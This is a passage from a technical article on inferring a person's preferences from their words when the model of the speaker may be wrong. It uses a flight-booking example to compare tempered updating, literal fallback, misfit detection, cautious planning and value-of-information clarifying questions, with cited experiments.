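In the experiments where people adapted successfully, they could check the speaker's words against the truth. Schuster and Degen's participants saw the gumballs, and Hawkins and colleagues' participants learned after each round which shape the speaker had meant. The best learner in Shah and colleagues' comparison also had tasks with known rewards. Nobody can observe a traveller's reward directly, but there are substitutes.

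In some situations, almost everyone wants the same thing. If 95% of travellers strongly dislike a 14-hour overnight layover, and this traveller calls one "fine, maybe a bit long", the remark is better evidence of their manners than of their preferences. It raises the learner's probability that they are courteous from 50% to 77%. When they then use the same words about an ordinary layover, the learner can put the probability of strong dislike at 66% instead of 50%.

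Choices that require the speaker to give something up are stronger evidence. Paying the equivalent of 0.7 more for a nonstop flight is worthwhile for someone who values avoiding the layover at 1, but not for someone who values it at 0.2. If the traveller who only ever hedges buys that flight with their own money, and chooses with a β of 3, the probability that they strongly dislike layovers rises from 50% to 80%. The purchase is also evidence that they are probably courteous, which helps the learner interpret everything else they say. It would be much weaker evidence if an employer were paying.

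Hearing more from the traveller helps only if the competing types would use the new words differently. For the traveller who always hedged, a single "It's too long" would settle which type is speaking, since courteous travellers never say it, but another hundred hedges would not.

To infer a person's reward from their choices, an AI needs a model of how people choose, and that model can be wrong too. Since the same person may need a different β for each kind of feedback, combining words with choices is safest when the AI is likely to misread them in different ways. A rating after the trip is a weak check on whether a traveller was just being polite, because a polite traveller will probably give a polite rating too.

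### A type that is missing from the list

Summing over types helps only if some type on the list resembles the real speaker. The traveller who cares about price but habitually refers to flights by airline is a test case. If they say "the JetBlue one" 60% of the time, a learner whose list contains only careful and random speakers does well, because this behaviour looks more random than careful. After 12 mentions of JetBlue in 20 requests, the learner puts the probability that the traveller cares about the airline at 54%, whereas the original learner reached odds of 400 to 1.

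A stronger habit removes this protection. If the traveller names JetBlue out of habit more than about 67% of the time, the requests look more like those of a careful airline-lover than like random choices, and the learner converges on the wrong reward. With JetBlue named in 18 of 20 requests, the learner's odds are about 1,400 to 1 in favour of the traveller caring about the airline. The learner can't detect the error from the requests, because a careful airline-lover would have about a 27% chance of naming JetBlue at least 18 times.

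The learner could add the missing type of speaker, giving a 10% chance that the traveller names the airline nine times out of ten whatever they want, and lowering the chance of careful choice from 60% to 50%. After those 18 mentions, the odds that the traveller cares about the airline would then be about 4 to 1 instead of 1,400 to 1. But the odds would drop just as far if the traveller really did care about it. Each added type that can explain the words without the reward makes the learner less likely to misread some people, but also makes it learn less from others.

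### Short conversations

Schuster and Degen's participants watched 20 or 25 videos before the test, and each partner in Build What I Mean gives 20 instructions, but a traveller booking a flight may say only one or two relevant things.

In the flight example, the learner can't infer anything about the traveller's type from one request. Until it knows what the traveller values, it expects careful and random travellers alike to be as likely to say "the JetBlue one" as "the cheap one", so the figure in the first row of the table stays at 40%. A second request changes that figure to 32% if the traveller repeats the first phrase and to 53% if they don't. With so few requests, the learner mostly averages over the types in the proportions it started with, so its initial estimate of how common each type is matters more than what it can learn about the individual.

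A single remark can reveal more about a speaker's trait if its form depends on that trait. In the mushroom task, for example, whether the speaker gave an instruction or a description revealed their horizon. "The JetBlue one" reveals less about whether the traveller chose with care, because its form is the same either way.

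## Updating less, falling back on literal meaning and asking

In a short conversation, the learner hears too little to work out what kind of speaker the person is. It can still limit the harm from a wrong speaker model, for instance by drawing weaker conclusions from each remark or by asking the person before booking anything.

### Tempered updating

The simplest repair is to raise the likelihood of each utterance to a power η between 0 and 1, which statisticians call tempering:

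$$P_\eta(w \mid u_{1:n}) \propto P(w)\prod_{i=1}^{n} P_{S_1}(u_i \mid w, s_i)^{\eta}$$

Grünwald and van Ommen (2014), in *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models*, call η the learning rate. When η is 1, the rule is ordinary Bayesian updating, and when η is 0, the learner keeps its prior whatever it hears.

In the flight example, an η of 1/6 makes a learner that assumes a β of 3 update as if β were 0.5. After the careless traveller's 11 to 9 split, the learner therefore assigns the airline the correct probability of 62% instead of 95%. A designer can also apply η to a trained speaker model that has no β to lower.

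η shrinks every update by the same factor, so it never changes an update's direction. With η at 1/6, the learner that takes "Great, another layover" at face value still becomes 99% sure that the traveller likes layovers, but after 30 such remarks instead of five. η also slows learning from reliable travellers. The ordinary learner is 95% sure that a traveller values JetBlue after two requests for it in a row, while the tempered learner needs 12.

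Tempering suits people who repeat themselves. When 20 requests contain only about five real choices, an η of 1/4 gives them roughly the right total weight. But it discounts every request equally, so a change of phrase doesn't get the extra weight it deserves.

Bissiri, Holmes and Walker (2013), in *A General Framework for Updating Belief Distributions*, explain why a power is a principled way to soften an update. They treat the new belief ν as a choice that balances fit to the data against distance from the prior π:

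$$\hat\nu = \arg\min_{\nu}\Big\{\eta\,\mathbb{E}_{w\sim\nu}\big[\ell(w,u)\big] + D(\nu \,\|\, \pi)\Big\}$$

Here $\ell(w,u)$ measures how badly the reward $w$ fits the words $u$, and $D$ is the KL divergence. The solution is proportional to $e^{-\eta\,\ell(w,u)}\,\pi(w)$, which is the tempered rule when $\ell$ is the negative logarithm of the utterance's probability. The KL divergence is used because it gives the same final belief whether the learner processes two remarks together or one after the other. The derivation allows any positive $\eta$, so the reason for choosing a value below 1 has to be doubt about the speaker model.

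### Choosing how much to temper

One way to set η, which Bissiri and colleagues suggest, is to imagine some data and decide how far it should move the learner's beliefs. A designer might decide that five identical requests for JetBlue should leave the learner 78% sure, which is odds of 3.5 to 1. Without tempering, the log odds would be 7.5, so η is $\ln(3.5)/7.5$, or about 1/6.

Grünwald and van Ommen learn η from the data with an algorithm called SafeBayes. For each candidate η, it forms beliefs from the earlier observations and scores how well they predict the next one. In one experiment, the true relationship was a flat line, and about half of the 100 data points lay exactly on it, but the models assumed equal noise everywhere. Ordinary Bayesian updating fitted a wavy curve and predicted badly. SafeBayes chose an η of about 0.4 and predicted well. Choosing η by ordinary Bayesian inference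 left the updates far too strong.

A conversation contains far fewer than 100 observations, and SafeBayes would score predictions of a traveller's words. Those predictions can improve while inferences about the reward get worse. If a designer has data from people whose rewards are known, it is safer to choose the η at which the learner is right 95% of the time when it is 95% sure. That η would still be too high for the most careless speakers and too low for the most careful.

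With any fixed η, the learner still converges on the wrong reward when a price-lover habitually names airlines. Miller and Dunson (2015), in *Robust Bayesian inference via coarsening*, avoid this by letting η shrink as data accumulate. They assume that the observations are only close to what the model describes. If the expected KL divergence between the two is $1/m$, their method is approximately tempering with

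$$\eta_n = \frac{m}{m+n}$$

so that $n$ requests carry the weight of $nm/(n+m)$ requests, which is always less than $m$.

The careless traveller's behaviour had a divergence of 0.17 from the model, so 5 is a reasonable value for $m$. With that value, if a price-lover says "the JetBlue one" 60% of the time out of habit, the learner's odds for the airline level off at about 4.5 to 1. The learner still favours the wrong reward, but it never becomes more than about 82% sure. For a reliable airline-lover, who says it 82% of the time, the odds level off at about 118 to 1. Miller and Dunson acknowledge that the conclusions are weaker than necessary when the model is better than expected.

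### Literal fallback

If the speaker model allows for false statements, tempering weakens even what a speaker states outright. Literal fallback keeps what the words say and discounts only what the choice of words implies:

$$P(w \mid u,s) \propto P(w)\,[\![u]\!](w)\,P_{S_1}(u \mid w,s)^{\eta}, \qquad \eta = 0$$

Suppose a traveller writes "I can't fly before nine, so book the JetBlue one". The learner books that flight and avoids early departures in future, but leaves its beliefs about airlines unchanged.

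Statisticians use a similar technique when they distrust part of a model. Miller and Dunson cite researchers who estimated the centre of a distribution from the sample median alone, so that errors in modelling the rest of the data mattered less. Bissiri and colleagues argue that such an update is valid if it uses the part of the information relevant to the question. Neither paper applies the idea to language.

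Falling back on literal meaning keeps the learner from reading too much into a remark. After five requests for "the cheap one", the probability that the traveller cares about legroom stays at 0.50 instead of falling to 0.10. The learner also doesn't treat a request meant only for today as a rule for the year. Milli and Dragan's proof that literal reading is more robust lends this some support, although their literal learner still infers preferences from what people choose.

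A learner that falls back on literal meaning misses real hints, such as those in the mushroom experiment's instructions. The pragmatic reading did not help with descriptions in that experiment, so a learner could use literal meaning for descriptions alone.

Falling back on literal meaning backfires when the literal meaning is false. After hearing "Great, another layover", the learner would rule out the possibility that the traveller dislikes layovers, and nothing the traveller said later could reverse this. If the learner gave rewards that contradict the words a weight of 0.1 instead of 0, it could recover, but one sarcastic remark would still raise its probability that the traveller likes layovers from 5% to 34%. Exaggerations and lies cause the same problem. The learner would need a model of the speaker to recognise irony and know when not to fall back.

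### Noticing when no reward fits

A learner can also check whether its model explains the speaker's behaviour at all. *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) builds this check into a robot arm that learns how to carry a cup. The robot infers β together with the reward. If some reward explains the person's behaviour, the robot infers a high β for that reward. If β is low under every reward, the person probably wants something the robot has no feature for. The robot can then stop and ask, or ignore the input.

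Twelve people guided the arm past a laptop. The robot's features included the laptop but not the person's body. When people tried to keep the cup away from the laptop, 10 of the 12 demonstrations produced high confidence in the right reward. When they tried to keep it away from their own bodies, β was low under every reward.

In a second study, 12 people pushed the arm while it moved, to correct the height or tilt of the cup. The robot compared each push with the weakest push that would have had the same effect on the features it knew. A much stronger push suggested that the person was trying to change something else. Estimating β significantly reduced the robot's regret when it lacked the relevant feature, and made no significant difference when it had the feature. Participants noticed fewer unwanted changes but did not rate the robot as better at completing the task, since ignoring a correction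 doesn't teach the robot what the person wanted.

The same check works on some speakers. Suppose 11 of 20 requests name JetBlue. A careful airline-lover would produce a split at least that even about 0.5% of the time, and a careful price-lover would name JetBlue at least that often about 0.02% of the time. A learner that stops updating when both figures are below 1% would detect the careless traveller in 43% of runs, including half of those in which it would otherwise have assigned at least 95% probability to the wrong reward. It would wrongly stop updating on a careful traveller in about 0.5% of runs.

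Every full sentence of free text is improbable, so a low probability alone means little. The learner has to compare the speaker's words with other ways of making the same point, much as the robot compared pushes.

The check misses errors that look like a different reward. In one of Bobu and colleagues' tests, some people keeping the cup away from their bodies also happened to keep it away from the laptop, and the robot confidently concluded that they cared about the laptop. Likewise, someone who cares about price and names JetBlue in 18 of 20 requests looks just like someone who cares about the airline.

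Consistent sarcasm also passes, because five "greats" fit someone who likes layovers. A check that includes the prior is better at detecting it. A learner that expects only 5% of travellers to like layovers gives five "greats" a probability of 1.8% in advance, which is low enough to raise doubts. But travellers who sincerely like layovers would raise the same doubts.

### Cautious planning

A learner that remains unsure can choose a flight that is acceptable under every plausible reward. In *Inverse Reward Design*, Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) developed this approach for designers who write a reward function for a machine. They treat the written function as evidence about what the designer wants, given the situations the designer had in mind. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) states the underlying assumption that designers tend to choose a function that leads to good behaviour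 in the training environment. This assumption is also a speaker model, with the written reward as the utterance.

If a traveller gives an assistant the rule "always the cheapest" while looking at daytime flights, the rule is weak evidence about whether they would accept a 3 a.m. departure. A learner that takes the context into account stays uncertain about such flights and can avoid them. *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023) describes ways to plan cautiously, including maximising the worst-case reward, preferring outcomes whose reward varies little across the candidate reward functions, and comparing each outcome with a reference point.

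If the page again includes a third flight worth 0.7 to either kind of traveller, that flight has the highest worst-case reward. A learner that maximises the worst case would always book it, even for someone who had proved that they value the airline. A milder rule subtracts one standard deviation from each flight's expected reward. A learner using this rule books JetBlue only when it is at least 94% sure that the traveller values the airline, compared with 70% for a learner that just maximises expected reward. After one request from a reliable traveller, the probability is 82%, so the cautious learner still books the third flight, which lowers the average reward by 0.12.

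Tempering makes cautious planning more effective, because caution doesn't help a learner that is already overconfident. After five mentions of JetBlue, the learner that assumes a β of 3 gives price a probability of 0.06%. If it considers only rewards with a probability of at least 1%, it ignores price and books JetBlue. Tempering with η at 1/6 raises the probability of price to 22%, so the learner books the third flight, which is a compromise. If the page has no compromise flight, both remaining options have a worst case of zero, and the learner can only guess or ask.

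### When a question is worth its cost

Write $V(b)$ for the expected reward of the best booking under the belief $b$. In the notation of Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, a question $q$ with possible answers $y$ is worth

$$\mathrm{VoI}(q) = \sum_y p(y \mid q,b)\,V(b_y) - V(b)$$

where $b_y$ is the belief after the answer $y$. The learner should ask if this exceeds the cost of the question to the user. *Proactive Service Agents* (2026) points out that the value can't be positive if the answer would change neither the learner's beliefs, nor what it is authorised to do, nor the value of its actions.

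An overconfident learner asks too rarely. Suppose a learner could ask which feature matters and always get the right answer. After five requests for JetBlue, a learner with the correct β of 0.5 is 78% sure, so the answer would raise its expected reward from 0.78 to 1, a gain of 0.22. After the same requests, a learner that assumes a β of 3 expects to gain less than 0.001 from asking.

Real answers are less reliable, and the learner has to interpret each one with its speaker model, as it does any other utterance. For example, a new traveller is equally likely to value the airline or the price. If the learner doesn't ask which, it books the third flight and gets a reward of 0.7. With an assumed β of 3, it expects the answer to be right 82% of the time. It therefore expects a reward of 0.82 from asking, and it books whatever the answer suggests. If the traveller answers as carelessly as someone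 with a β of 0.5, the booking is right only 56% of the time. Asking then lowers the average reward by 0.14 and also takes time.

*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) proves that under suitable conditions the information from a question never lowers the expected reward, before any penalty for asking. The proof averages over the answers that the learner's own user model predicts, so it doesn't rule out the loss of 0.14.

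The learner can reduce this problem by choosing questions that people are likely to answer informatively. A polite traveller may say a layover is "fine" whatever they think of it. Politeness is less likely to affect their answer to "Would you pay $60 to avoid it?", though that question works less well if their employer is paying.

Sometimes the learner should act and let the user correct mistakes. If the learner is 82% sure and the traveller always corrects a wrong booking, acting first causes less trouble on average unless a correction is more than 5.5 times as much trouble as a question. But a traveller who is too polite to complain won't correct a wrong booking, and the learner will mistake their silence for approval.

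### Experiments on clarification

Dong and colleagues tested the formula with GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, both from 2025. The tasks were guessing animals, diagnosing illnesses, shopping from incomplete requests, and predicting which flight a traveller would choose after seeing five earlier choices. The models estimated the probabilities themselves. The method matched or beat the best alternative in 18 of 20 conditions, even though the researchers tuned the alternatives for each condition.

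It did worse when questions were expensive. In a combined test of animals and diagnoses, Gemini scored as follows.

| Cost per question | Value of information | Best alternative |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 8.64 | 8.30 |
| 0.05 | 5.01 | 3.65 |
| 0.10 | 1.38 | 2.28 |
| 0.20 | −0.96 | 0 |

In the last row, the best alternative was to never ask. A learner with accurate probabilities would do at least that well on average, so Gemini probably overestimated how much it would learn from the answers.

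Nguyen-Hien and colleagues tested a similar method, REVOIR, on simulated cooking tasks with hidden preferences such as "use non-dairy milk". The assistant keeps a weighted list of guesses about what the user wants, imagines how the user would answer a question under each guess, and compares asking with acting. Given examples of users, it satisfied 56.0% of new users' preferences and 58.8% for users in the examples. Asking more questions did not guarantee a better result. A model trained specifically to ask clarifying questions asked about five times as many as REVOIR and satisfied 44% of preferences, and always asking did about six percentage points worse than REVOIR.

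The same researchers compared ways of choosing questions on ambiguous factual queries. With GPT-5.4-mini, methods that aimed only to reduce uncertainty gave answers of similar quality to methods that considered whether the reply would matter, but they needed 1.3 to 2.8 times as many questions. General reasoning did not replace either approach, because the model asked very few questions when its reasoning effort was set above low.

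REVOIR looks only one question ahead, so it can undervalue questions. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026) notes that an answer can be useful because it makes a better follow-up question possible. For instance, the answer to "Is this trip for work?" may not change the booking by itself, but the assistant can use it to decide whether to ask about meeting times or price.

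In *PleaSQLarify*, Chan, Sevastjanova and El-Assady (2026) studied ambiguous database requests. Their system asks the question that should reduce uncertainty most, then discards every interpretation that conflicts with the answer. With simulated answers, it often settled on one meaning within three to five turns. Discarding interpretations is risky if people make mistakes. If each answer were right 82% of the time, all the answers would be right in only 55% of three-question conversations and 37% of five-question ones. Users can undo a decision in the interface, which reduces this risk.

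The simulated users in these experiments have definite wishes and mostly answer truthfully. REVOIR's internal model of the user differed from the simulator, and the method still worked in a test with inattentive simulated users. These results are encouraging, but they are better evidence about when to ask than about how well a learner would interpret a polite or self-interested answer.

### Which errors each repair addresses

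The repairs work best together, because each leaves errors that another can reduce. None of them reliably corrects for a speaker whose words consistently point to the wrong reward.

| Repair | Errors it reduces | Errors it leaves | Cost with a reliable speaker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tempered updating | Overestimated reliability, repeated phrases counted as new evidence | Sarcasm and habits that reverse the evidence | Slower learning |
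| Literal fallback | Teaching, lasting scope or meaningful silence that the speaker never intended | Irony, exaggeration, lies, words that mean different things to different groups | Missed hints |
| Misfit detection | Words that fit none of the candidate rewards | Words that fit a wrong reward well | Occasional false alarms |
| Cautious planning | Bad bookings when the learner knows it is unsure | Overconfidence, a true reward missing from the candidates | Compromise bookings |
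| Clarifying questions | Unclear scope, preferences the speaker hasn't mentioned | Careless, polite or self-interested answers | The user's time |
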